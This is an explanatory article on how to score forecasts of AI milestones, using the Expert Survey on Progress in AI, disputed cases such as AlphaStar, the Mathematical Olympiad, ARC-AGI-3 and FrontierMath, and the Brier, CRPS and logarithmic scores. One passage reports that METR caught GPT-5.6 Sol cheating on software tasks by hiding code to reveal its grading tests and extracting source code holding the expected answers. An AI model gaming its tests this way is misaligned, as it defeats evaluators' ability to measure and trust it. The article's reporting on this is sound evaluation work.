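# Scoring AI milestone forecasts when some of the milestones have already been reached

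## What a milestone forecast says and when it can be checked

A milestone forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a described achievement, or milestone, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics contest. The forecaster gives the milestone either a date or a probability. Many forecasts of AI progress are lists of milestones. For example, in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked machine learning researchers when a system would be able to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a standard method for sorting a list. The system would get only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort at work. The median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%.

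The three answers are points on a curve that shows how the chance that the milestone has arrived grows with time. Subtracting each point from the next gives the chance of arrival in each period: 10% for the first three years, 40% for years three to ten, 40% for years ten to twenty, and 10% for anything later, including never. Suppose the milestone came in year six. The forecast would not have been four years off, because the researchers gave only even odds of arrival by year ten. A straight line between the two nearest answers puts the chance of arrival by year six at about 27%. Events with that chance happen often, so the arrival would neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

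A forecast of this kind is therefore a probability distribution over dates, described by three points. A single event is very weak evidence about its accuracy unless the event falls far out in a tail.

### Two ways of asking the same thing

AI Impacts asked its questions in two ways and gave each respondent only one. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent says how many years it will take until the chance of reaching the milestone is 10%, 50% and 90%. The Python answers above came from this framing. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had already asked AI experts by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of human-level machine intelligence, with a box to tick for "never". Under the fixed-years framing, the respondent says how likely the milestone is within a given number of years. For the Python item, the median answers were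 50% within 10 years, 79% within 20 and 90% within 50.

Both questions sample the same curve, so a consistent respondent would draw the same curve either way, but the two groups of researchers drew different ones. On Python, they agreed about year ten, but at year twenty one group's figure was 90% and the other's was 79%. They differed more on laundry, where researchers asked to name a year for a 90% chance gave a median of ten years, while those asked for the probability at year ten gave a median of 55%. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the main paper on the 2016 survey, found framing effects in all their prediction questions, with the fixed-years wording usually producing later dates. They knew of no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

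The survey team also had to combine many people's answers into one forecast. They fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers and then took the mean of all the curves. For the Python item, which 36 people answered across the two framings, the mean curve crossed 50% at 8.2 years, while the median answer under fixed probabilities was ten years. If the milestone had been reached in year nine, one published figure would have been too early and the other too late. A gamma curve also always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never be reached. Other methods are possible. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes how Tom Adamczewski later reworked the answers from the 2023 survey and released his code for others to use.

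### The vocabulary of scoring

The scorer first reaches a verdict, which is a judgement, under stated rules, of whether a milestone had been reached by a given date. "By June 2026 a system could write this Python code" is a verdict if the scorer has said what would count. A checkpoint is a single date at which the scorer compares every forecast on a list with its verdict. The ten-year checkpoint for the 2016 survey was in mid-2026.

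The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With *p* for the probability and *o* for the outcome (1 if the milestone has arrived, 0 if it has not), the score over *N* forecasts is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the milestone in the Python forecast is reached in year six, the 10% forecast for year three scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, because the milestone has not been reached by then. The 50% forecast for year ten scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and the 90% forecast for year twenty scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The three scores are the same if the milestone is reached in year fifteen, five years after the even-odds date instead of four years before it, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone has been reached.

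The framing of the question affects the score. The 90% and 55% forecasts are both medians from the same survey, about the same task and date. If no lab could build the laundry-folding system by the ten-year checkpoint, the 90% forecast scores 0.81 and the 55% forecast about 0.30. If some lab could, the scores are 0.01 and about 0.20.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated group gives each of twenty milestones a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, about ten should have arrived by then. Calibration is measured across a set of forecasts, so nobody can judge it from the Python item alone. It is also a fairly weak test by itself, because a forecaster who couldn't tell which of the twenty milestones were more likely would pass by giving each one 50%, on the grounds that half of such milestones usually arrive.

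Statisticians call a date censored when it is only partly known. If a milestone has not arrived by October 2026, its date is right-censored, because a scorer knows only that it is later than that. If testers found no system able to do a task in 2019 and found one in 2021, the date is interval-censored, because it lies between the two tests. Censored dates can still be used to score forecasts. If a milestone has not arrived after ten years, that counts against a researcher who gave it a 90% chance of arriving by then, but hardly counts against one who gave it 5%.

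### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The 2016 survey was the first wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts has run four waves, all led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves. AI Impacts published the fourth wave in September 2026, and the figures for it here come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

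| Wave | Answers collected | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate | Ten-year checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% | Mid-2026 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | Mid-2032 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six publication venues | 2,778 | 15% | October 2033 |
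| 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 analysed, of 2,052 | 10% | December 2034 |

The drop from 2,052 to 1,580 in the last wave came from removing people whom AI Impacts had invited by mistake. Portfolio also cites the survey team's warning that the sample probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers have the most direct knowledge of what a well-funded lab can do.

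The first wave had 32 tasks, ranging from winning the World Series of Poker to proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Under fixed probabilities, the median respondent gave even odds of the first within three years and the second within fifty. Each researcher saw four random tasks, and at least 24 people answered for each task. By 2023 the list had grown to 39 tasks. Of these, 32 matched the 2022 wave word for word, and the other seven included building a payment processing website and fine-tuning a language model. The larger sample yielded about 250 estimates per task. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025), AI Impacts says that it has kept almost all the questions identical from wave to wave, apart from additions and a few minor edits to keep the task descriptions accurate. Because its questions repeat, ESPAI is the main worked case for scoring milestone forecasts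 or tracking how they change.

### Why anyone scores the near ones

ESPAI respondents also forecast when much larger events would happen. The best known is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. The 2023 respondents gave the same chance by 2047, and the 2024 respondents, according to Portfolio, by 2042. These are the forecasts that bear on how long governments and developers have to prepare, and nobody can fully check them for decades.

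Forecasts about the narrow tasks can be checked much sooner. The 2016 respondents expected AI to achieve 20 of the 32 within ten years, and in their 2017 paper Grace and colleagues saw this as a source of "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". If the researchers' forecasts about laundry and poker proved accurate, people would have some grounds for taking their HLMI forecasts seriously, and if not, for discounting them.

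The survey asked each person about only four tasks, which is too few for a scorer to tell whether an individual forecaster is good or lucky. Someone who flips a coin for each of four yes-or-no outcomes gets all of them right one time in sixteen. A scorer can, however, test the pooled forecast of the whole group.

Even a good record for the group may not carry over to distant questions. A researcher forecasting a task five years ahead can draw on colleagues' unpublished work and the recent trend in a benchmark. Neither helps much in forecasting a machine that outperforms people at everything, which may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. The ESPAI answers give this objection some support. In 2023 the respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of the full automation of labour, meaning all occupations, by 2116. The two descriptions are so similar that Grace, Sandkühler and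 colleagues cannot say what accounts for the gap. If the two events happen close together, at least one of those dates is wrong by decades, and scoring ten-year forecasts about laundry would not have revealed the error.

The same paper lists such framing effects and the wide scatter of individual answers among the signs that its respondents are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of this kind can also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

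If AI progress is regular enough, however, a group that reads the trend well over ten years should keep some of that skill over thirty. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues conceded that a long-running study of political forecasting had found experts worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they also noted that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been strikingly regular, and that the average of many forecasts tends to beat the forecast of a random individual. A ten-year record cannot settle whether AI progress is that regular.

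If a group badly misjudged the near milestones, there is little reason to trust its date for HLMI, but judging them well shows skill only on the easier problem. AI Impacts treats the survey's forecasts as rough estimates, and argues that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. If so, even partial evidence about how good those guesses are is useful.

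Three difficulties make it hard to get that evidence from a list of milestones. First, scorers can't always tell whether a milestone has been reached. Careful scorers can disagree about whether a program is "concise" and "human-readable", and because the survey's questions concern what a leading lab could build, a milestone can be reached without anyone demonstrating it. Second, the fixed-years answers from 2016 run to 2066, and a scorer who starts before then has arrival dates only for the milestones that came soonest, with "not yet" for all the others. Third, AI Impacts kept every 2016 task in the later waves, whether or not some system could already do it, so in October 2023 researchers were still estimating when an AI would be able to write simple Python code.

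## Deciding whether and when a milestone was reached

Judges have to decide when a milestone was reached as well as whether it was, and most milestones have several possible dates. A task becomes feasible when some lab could build a system that does it. A lab then has to build the system, announce it, and convince judges that it meets the milestone's description. These steps can be months or years apart, so the choice of date can determine whether a milestone counts as reached by a given checkpoint.

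A milestone can be reached weeks before it is announced. According to Gizmodo, AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two world-class professionals in December 2018. Its maker, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, announced the wins on 24 January 2019. A scorer judging whether such a win happened by the end of 2018 would answer yes using the date of the matches, but no using the date of the announcement.

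Judges may also disagree about whether a milestone was reached at all. One ESPAI task is to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts it as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Nearly three years after Agent57 was published, Levermore (2023) marked the task as not reached in a post on AI Impacts' site that scored the 2016 forecasts. The disagreement may come from the word "all", since Atari's console had hundreds of games.

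### Feasible, or achieved and made public

ESPAI respondents forecast the earliest of these dates. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), as in the other waves, a task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would want to. This definition is useful to people who want to know what the technology permits, because labs skip many feasible tasks that bring neither money nor fame. But it makes the forecasts hard to score, because labs don't announce what they could have built.

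Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 machine learning researchers, most of them in the autumn of 2019. They reused 18 of the 2016 tasks but asked when each would be "achieved and made public", to make it easier to determine objectively whether a forecast had come true. They also changed some of the task descriptions.

| Task | ESPAI description | 2019 description |
|---|---|---|
| Song | Good enough to reach the US Top 40 | Reaches the US Top 40 |
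| Fiction | A novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | A novel that reaches the list |
| LEGO | Assemble any set with non-specialised robot hardware | Assemble any set with specialised robot hardware |
| History essay | High-school essay that would get high grades | Ten-page college essay that would get high grades |

It is easy to check whether a song by a machine has entered the charts. But a forecast of that event also covers whether a label would promote the song and whether listeners would buy it, so a researcher who was right about the technology could still be wrong about the music business. A verdict on one version of a task doesn't apply to another version, even if both have the same short name.

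ESPAI counts a milestone as feasible once a leading lab could implement it in less than a year, so an achievement shows that the task was already feasible at an earlier date. DeepMind published Agent57 five to six months after most of the 2019 respondents had answered. If Agent57 counts as reaching the Atari milestone, then the milestone was evidently already feasible in ESPAI's sense when they answered. In the sense that Zhang and colleagues used, it had not yet been reached, and the respondents gave it a 50% chance of being reached by 2024.

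Levermore built this year of grace into his scoring. In February 2023, about six and a half years after the first wave, he compared what labs had publicly achieved with the forecasts for five and a half years. By the same logic, verdicts for the ten-year checkpoint of the 2016 survey should stay open until mid-2027, since a system that some lab shows next spring would prove that the task was feasible in mid-2026. (This assumes that the year runs from the checkpoint. If it covers a whole project from its first day, a result that took three years to build proves less.)

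Failure to reach a milestone is much weaker evidence about feasibility than success is. One of the 2016 tasks was to play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best human players. An annual competition tests this, and no program had managed it when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022. Academic labs, which have relatively little computing power, had won the competition in most years, so perhaps no large lab had tried. The organisers suspected instead that deep learning was poorly suited to the game. Both explanations fit the record of failure, but only the second would mean that the task was infeasible. For several language tasks, such as the history essay, Zhang and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested recent models.

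Levermore counted only public achievements, so he expected his total to be too low. If a scorer tries to correct for this by guessing what labs could do in private, the new total could be too high or too low, and the scorer won't know which.

The two definitions also make the surveys harder to compare. A milestone can't be achieved and public before it is feasible, so the change of definition should make the 2019 forecasts later than the 2016 ones. It could fully explain why the date by which respondents gave Angry Birds a 50% chance was about two years later in 2019. But the equivalent date for the best-selling novel was about 25 years earlier in 2019, which the change of definition can't explain.

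### A condition in the description: StarCraft

The ESPAI task for StarCraft II is to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar is the obvious candidate, and whether it reached the milestone depends on both its win rate against the best players and whether it played from video.

One condition is that the program play from video. DeepMind (2019) wrote in January that AlphaStar's neural network received a list of units and their properties directly from the game's interface. In October, DeepMind announced a version with "the same kind of constraints that humans play under", including a camera view that limited what the program could see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a special action for moving this view around the map, along with delays and a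 cap on actions per minute. The program still received data about the game instead of video. Oriol Vinyals, the lead researcher, told Rock Paper Shotgun that it perceives through a computer interface and "sees numbers".

The other condition is the strength of the opponents. The October version ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the European server, so it was very strong but below the best players.

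Like Levermore, Zhang and colleagues treat the milestone as not reached, but they write that AlphaStar used video input, so their verdict rests only on its playing strength. If AlphaStar had beaten the world champion, they would have had to call the milestone reached, while a scorer working from DeepMind's own account would not have.

The video condition matters because picking out dozens of overlapping units from moving images is a vision problem on top of the strategy problem, and some respondents may have added years to their forecasts for it. Dropping the condition means scoring those forecasts against an easier task than the one respondents were given. Although AlphaStar did not reach the milestone, it was still feasible in 2019 if DeepMind could have added vision and the missing playing strength within a year. Outsiders have no good way of finding out whether it could have.

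### Competing definitions: the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. "An AI wins gold" sounds like a clear milestone. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that one of its models had scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

Forecasters had been using several definitions of the event. The strictest comes from the IMO Grand Challenge, which researchers set up in 2019. The system receives the problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and must answer in Lean within the students' time limit. Its makers must also release it as open source before the contest begins. Neither Google DeepMind's result nor OpenAI's met this definition, since both models wrote their proofs in English and neither company had released its model. Only Google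 DeepMind's result meets a definition that requires official marking, because the contest's coordinators marked it, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs. Both results meet a definition that requires only a gold-level score.

A year earlier, two Google DeepMind systems had together scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean for them, and some solutions took up to three days. If the systems had earned one more point, a scorer who ignored the time limit would have dated the milestone to 2024, a year earlier than a scorer who enforced it.

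These definitions are all reasonable. Lean proofs remove doubts about marking, and an early public release lets others rule out human help during the contest. But it is a mistake to apply a single verdict to forecasts made under different definitions.

### Bundled criteria: "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general AI" will be devised, tested and publicly announced. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

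- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
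- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified". It should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. Metaculus added this requirement so that four specialised programs wired together would not count.

Different systems may meet different parts of a milestone in different years, and none of those dates is the date the milestone was reached. In 2023, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, above the 600 that was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. That did not establish whether even the SAT part had been met, because OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot count the exams in it. For the Turing test part, Metaculus's administrators had to work out from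 old transcripts what a silver-level test would involve.

People also disagree about which requirement is hardest to meet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the Turing test the hardest because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who try to catch the machine out. On the play-money betting site Manifold, a trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against the event because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

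Bundling several tests into one milestone makes the forecasts hard to learn from. If a forecaster gives each of the four tests an 80% chance of being passed by some date, the chance of all four is about 41% if the tests are treated as independent, but 80% if either all of them will be passed by then or none will. We can't tell from a bad score on the bundle whether the forecaster misjudged one of the tests or the links between them. And if the only test left is an old video game that no lab cares about, we may learn little about general AI from the date it is passed.

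### Disputes about measurement

Forecasters can avoid arguments about words such as "weakly general" by naming a benchmark and a score, but events in 2026 showed that this still leaves much open to dispute.

#### Two test set-ups

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026. The scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

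Whether a forecast that some AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 has come true depends on the test set-up. Every published Astra run under the Provider Adapter passes, including the one with reasoning effort set to "none", which scored 96.7%. Every run under the Standard harness fails. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The forecast is ambiguous if it names only the benchmark.

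Scorers who date a milestone from news reports also risk comparing results from different tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

#### Three ways to count cheating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

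METR (2026) published three estimates from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard rule points to "no" for a forecast that some model would reach a 24-hour horizon by July 2026, while the other rules point to "yes". The choice of rule also changes how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be far ahead of both.

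Each treatment can be defended. A model that finds a hole in a test has shown some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, though it seems neutral. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Even under the standard rule, the interval runs from well below 24 hours to well above it, so the verdict on the 24-hour forecast is closer to "probably not" than to "no".

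#### A benchmark corrected after the forecasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, the institute released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. According to the site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

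In May, before the benchmark was corrected, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a 4% chance to a top score of 90% or more in 2026. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. That score may have been impossible on the original problems. If the answer key was wrong on all 19 of the problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%. The traders' forecast therefore depended on typing errors and faulty proofs they didn't know about, as well as on how good AI would become at mathematics.

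Question writers had chosen opposite rules for this situation. The Tier 4 market was to use an updated version if it was of "comparable difficulty". Another Manifold question about FrontierMath counts only the original benchmark. The writer of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* planned to ask Epoch for scores on the original problems and to use a best guess if that failed. Using the original set keeps the target that people forecast, but it also keeps the errors. The corrected set measures mathematical ability better but changes the target, and somebody has to decide whether its difficulty is comparable.

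The correction made a forecast of a 90% score very hard to score, but a forecast of which company would lead could still be scored. Epoch announced that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### Ways to handle a doubtful case

A scorer can read the description strictly. AlphaStar then fails on the video requirement alone, whatever its playing strength. Strict readings leave little room for the scorer's own opinions, but they tend to give late dates, because a real system rarely matches every clause of a description written years earlier. This favours forecasters who expected slow progress. Occasionally a strict reading gives too early a date, because a system meets the wording of a description but misses its point. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether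 the market's author would call the system that satisfies Metaculus's stricter question on general AI general.

Reading by intent avoids both absurdities. The scorer asks what the forecasters were trying to predict and ignores conditions that don't matter to it. But forecasters seldom recorded their intent, so the scorer has to guess it after seeing what the systems can do. For example, a scorer impressed by AlphaStar is likely to decide that the StarCraft task was about strategy, while an unimpressed one is likely to decide that it was about playing as humans do, including by looking at the screen. The scorer's own view of AI progress therefore biases the judgment, and it can do so in either direction.

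A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one person's view, but panels are slow and may not agree until long after the event. A panel also doesn't average out views that its members share. The "weak AGI" market on Manifold depended on agreement among industry experts, and one trader refused to bet on the grounds that such experts are biased.

Instead of a yes or no, the scorer can give a probability *q* that the milestone was met. A forecast of *p* then gets the average of its two possible Brier scores, weighted by *q*:

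*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

If the scorer gives a probability *q* that a milestone was met, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is 60%, a forecast of 90% gets 0.33, one of 50% gets 0.25 and one of 10% gets 0.49. The second term is the same for every forecaster (0.24 here), so their ranking depends only on how close their forecasts are to the scorer's probability. This method accounts for the scorer's uncertainty, but it favours forecasters who hedged. Even if the milestone was in fact met, someone who said 90% does worse than someone who said 50%, because the scorer was unsure.

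If a milestone has been reached but its date is uncertain, the scorer can record a range of dates, from the last credible failure to the first credible success, and treat the milestone as interval-censored. The start of the range is hard to set when the milestone is defined by feasibility, because a small lab's failure does not show that a large one would have failed. The range may therefore stretch back for years, and a wide range hardly distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones. The score then depends mainly on games and benchmarks, which people test often, and very little on tasks such as phone banking.

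Finally, the scorer can annul the question and drop it from the total. This is fair if the doubtful questions are a random sample of the list, but they usually aren't. Disputes arise when systems have come close, so annulment removes near misses and narrow successes and leaves milestones that have clearly been reached or are clearly far off. Those are often easier to forecast, so the group's record will look better than it is.

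### Fixing the rule before seeing the scores

The choice among these rules can affect a forecaster's score more than the quality of the forecast does. Someone who gave a 10% chance that a model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.81 under the Provider Adapter, and 0.01 under the Standard harness if no other model passes by December. Five disputed milestones with two defensible readings each allow 32 possible sets of verdicts, and some will give the forecasters much better scores than others. Levermore judged that labs had reached ten of the 32 tasks from 2016, but his 90% interval ran from seven to fifteen.

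This can go wrong even when the scorer is honest. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled its researchers, given what the model could do elsewhere. They examined the harness and argued for one that retains the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations. Their argument may well be right, and ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of harness. But they went looking because the score was low. Researchers who get a surprisingly high score have much less reason to look for a setting that would lower it, so repairs made after the results are in will tend to raise scores, even if every repair is justified. Scorers known for optimism or pessimism about AI are likewise more inclined to look for problems with a verdict that surprises them.

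METR's rule on cheating shows the benefit of deciding early. METR already counted cheating as failure, so its method gives 11.3 hours, and nobody can accuse it of picking the lowest of the three figures. Such a rule ensures that the result did not influence the choice, but it does not make the figure accurate, as METR's own warning makes clear.

Scorers cannot foresee every dispute, and few would have written a rule for a benchmark with errors in 42% of its problems. They can set a default for these cases, such as applying the strict reading unless a panel that has not seen the forecasts votes otherwise. If the default does not cover a dispute, they can publish the total score under each reading so that readers can see whether the forecasters' record depends on the choice.

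## Scoring a date forecast when the event came early or has not come

The obvious way to score a date forecast is to count the years between the forecast date and the date the milestone arrived. In 2016, the median answers for when AI would write simple Python code were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance and 20 years for a 90% chance. If a system first did this in year five, the 50% forecast was off by five years.

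This figure depends only on the middle answer. Suppose another forecaster had answered 9, 10 and 11 years. She would have thought arrival by year five very unlikely, while the survey answers gave it about a one-in-five chance. Both forecasts are off by five years, but the early arrival should count much more heavily against hers.

A scorer also can't calculate years of error for a milestone that hasn't arrived. In February 2023, Levermore judged that no system could yet assemble any LEGO set, a task with median answers of 5, 10 and 15 years. Leaving such tasks out biases the sample, because only the milestones that came soonest remain.

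Better scores use the whole forecast. Let *F*(*t*) be the forecast probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years of the survey. Joining the Python answers with straight lines gives, between years three and ten,

*F*(*t*) = 0.10 + 0.40 × (*t* − 3)/7

so *F*(5) is about 0.21 and *F*(5.5) about 0.24.

### The Brier score at a checkpoint

The Brier score of one forecast at a checkpoint *c* is (*F*(*c*) − *o*)², where *F*(*c*) is the forecast probability that the milestone is reached by *c*, and *o* is 1 if it has been reached and 0 if it has not. Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts at 5.5 years and judged that the Python milestone had been reached. Its forecast probability was 24%, so its score is (0.24 − 1)², or about 0.58. The score also works for a milestone counted as not reached, such as the LEGO task, which had a forecast probability of 14% and so scores (0.14 − 0)², or about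 0.02.

Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the respondents had been asked about, instead of drawing straight lines between their answers. For Python that probability was 10%, which gives a score of 0.81. He acknowledges that this penalises the experts unfairly, but the rounding helps them on milestones that have not arrived. The answers for beating the best humans at Angry Birds were 2, 4 and 6 years, so straight lines give 80% at year 5.5 and a Brier score of 0.64. Rounding down to 50% lowers the score to 0.25.

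A checkpoint's weakness is that it tests the forecast at only one date. If the Python milestone arrived in year five, the same forecast scores 0.02 at a checkpoint in year four and 0.57 at 5.5 years. A checkpoint also gives the forecast the same score whether the milestone arrived the day before or years before.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) removes the choice of checkpoint by adding up the Brier scores at every date:

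CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *o*(*t*))² d*t*

Here *o*(*t*) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. The score is in years, and lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the CRPS generalises the absolute error. Someone who names a single date with certainty therefore scores the number of years by which they were wrong.

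If the Python milestone arrives in year five, the dates before arrival add 0.06 years to the score, because the forecast gave a low probability to arrival that early. The dates from arrival to year twenty add about 3.1, for a total of 3.2 years. A forecaster who was certain of year ten would score 5 years.

Because the CRPS is measured in years, forecasts about distant milestones can dominate a total. The 2016 answers for proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals were 10, 50 and 90 years. If that milestone were reached in year ten, it would add about 24 years to the total, more than seven times as much as the Python milestone. A scorer could divide each score by the length of the forecast, but would then have to decide how much each milestone should count.

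The CRPS also breaks down for a forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive. If she gives "never" 10%, her curve levels off at 90%. Once the milestone arrives, every later year adds 0.01 to her score, without end, so the scorer needs to stop counting at a fixed date.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its form depends on what the scorer knows about the date.

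| What the scorer knows | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| The milestone arrived at date *T* | ln *f*(*T*), where *f* is the slope of *F* |
| It arrived between *a* and *b* | ln[*F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)] |
| It had not arrived by *c* | ln[1 − *F*(*c*)] |

Higher scores are better. If testers found no system able to write the Python code at year five but found one at year 6.5, the forecast probability for that period is 0.30 − 0.21, or about 0.086, and the score is about −2.46. For the LEGO task at year 5.5, the score is ln(0.86), or about −0.15. It falls to −0.69 if no system can do the task by year ten, and to −2.30 if none can by year fifteen.

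It is much easier to put a high probability on "any time after year 5.5, or never" than on a particular period of eighteen months, so the gap between −0.15 and −2.46 does not show that the researchers understood LEGO better than Python. A wider range also gives a better score. If the scorer knew only that the Python milestone had arrived between years three and ten, the score would be −0.92. Different forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if the scores cover the same milestones and use the same information about dates.

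The table below compares the two Python forecasts if the milestone arrived in year five.

| Score | 3, 10 and 20 years | 9, 10 and 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years from the median | 5 | 5 |
| Brier score at year 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| CRPS to year 20 | 3.2 | 4.0 to 4.1 |
| Logarithmic score, exact date | −2.86 | −4.50 |
| Logarithmic score, years 5 to 6.5 | −2.46 | −4.09 |

The wider forecast does better on every score except years of error. If the milestone had arrived halfway through the tenth year, the narrow forecast would have had a logarithmic score of −0.92 for the exact date, against −2.86 for the wider one. It should score better in that case, because a narrow forecast that proves right is more useful.

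The main weakness of the logarithmic score is that a forecaster who gives an event 0% gets minus infinity if it happens, and no number of good forecasts can make up for that. This is a practical problem for ESPAI because many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%, as Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Some of them probably meant "very unlikely" or "almost certain". A scorer can replace 0% with 1% or 0.1%, but the choice then determines how badly those respondents score.

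The logarithmic score also gives no credit for near misses. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) calls it "local" because it depends only on the probability given to the event that occurred. Suppose two forecasters both gave 9% to the period from year 5 to year 6.5, but one put the rest of her probability on year 7 and the other on year 50. If the event happens in that period, they get the same logarithmic score, while the CRPS strongly favours the first forecaster.

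### What makes a score proper

A score is proper if forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier score, the CRPS and the logarithmic score are all strictly proper when the scorer knows the outcome.

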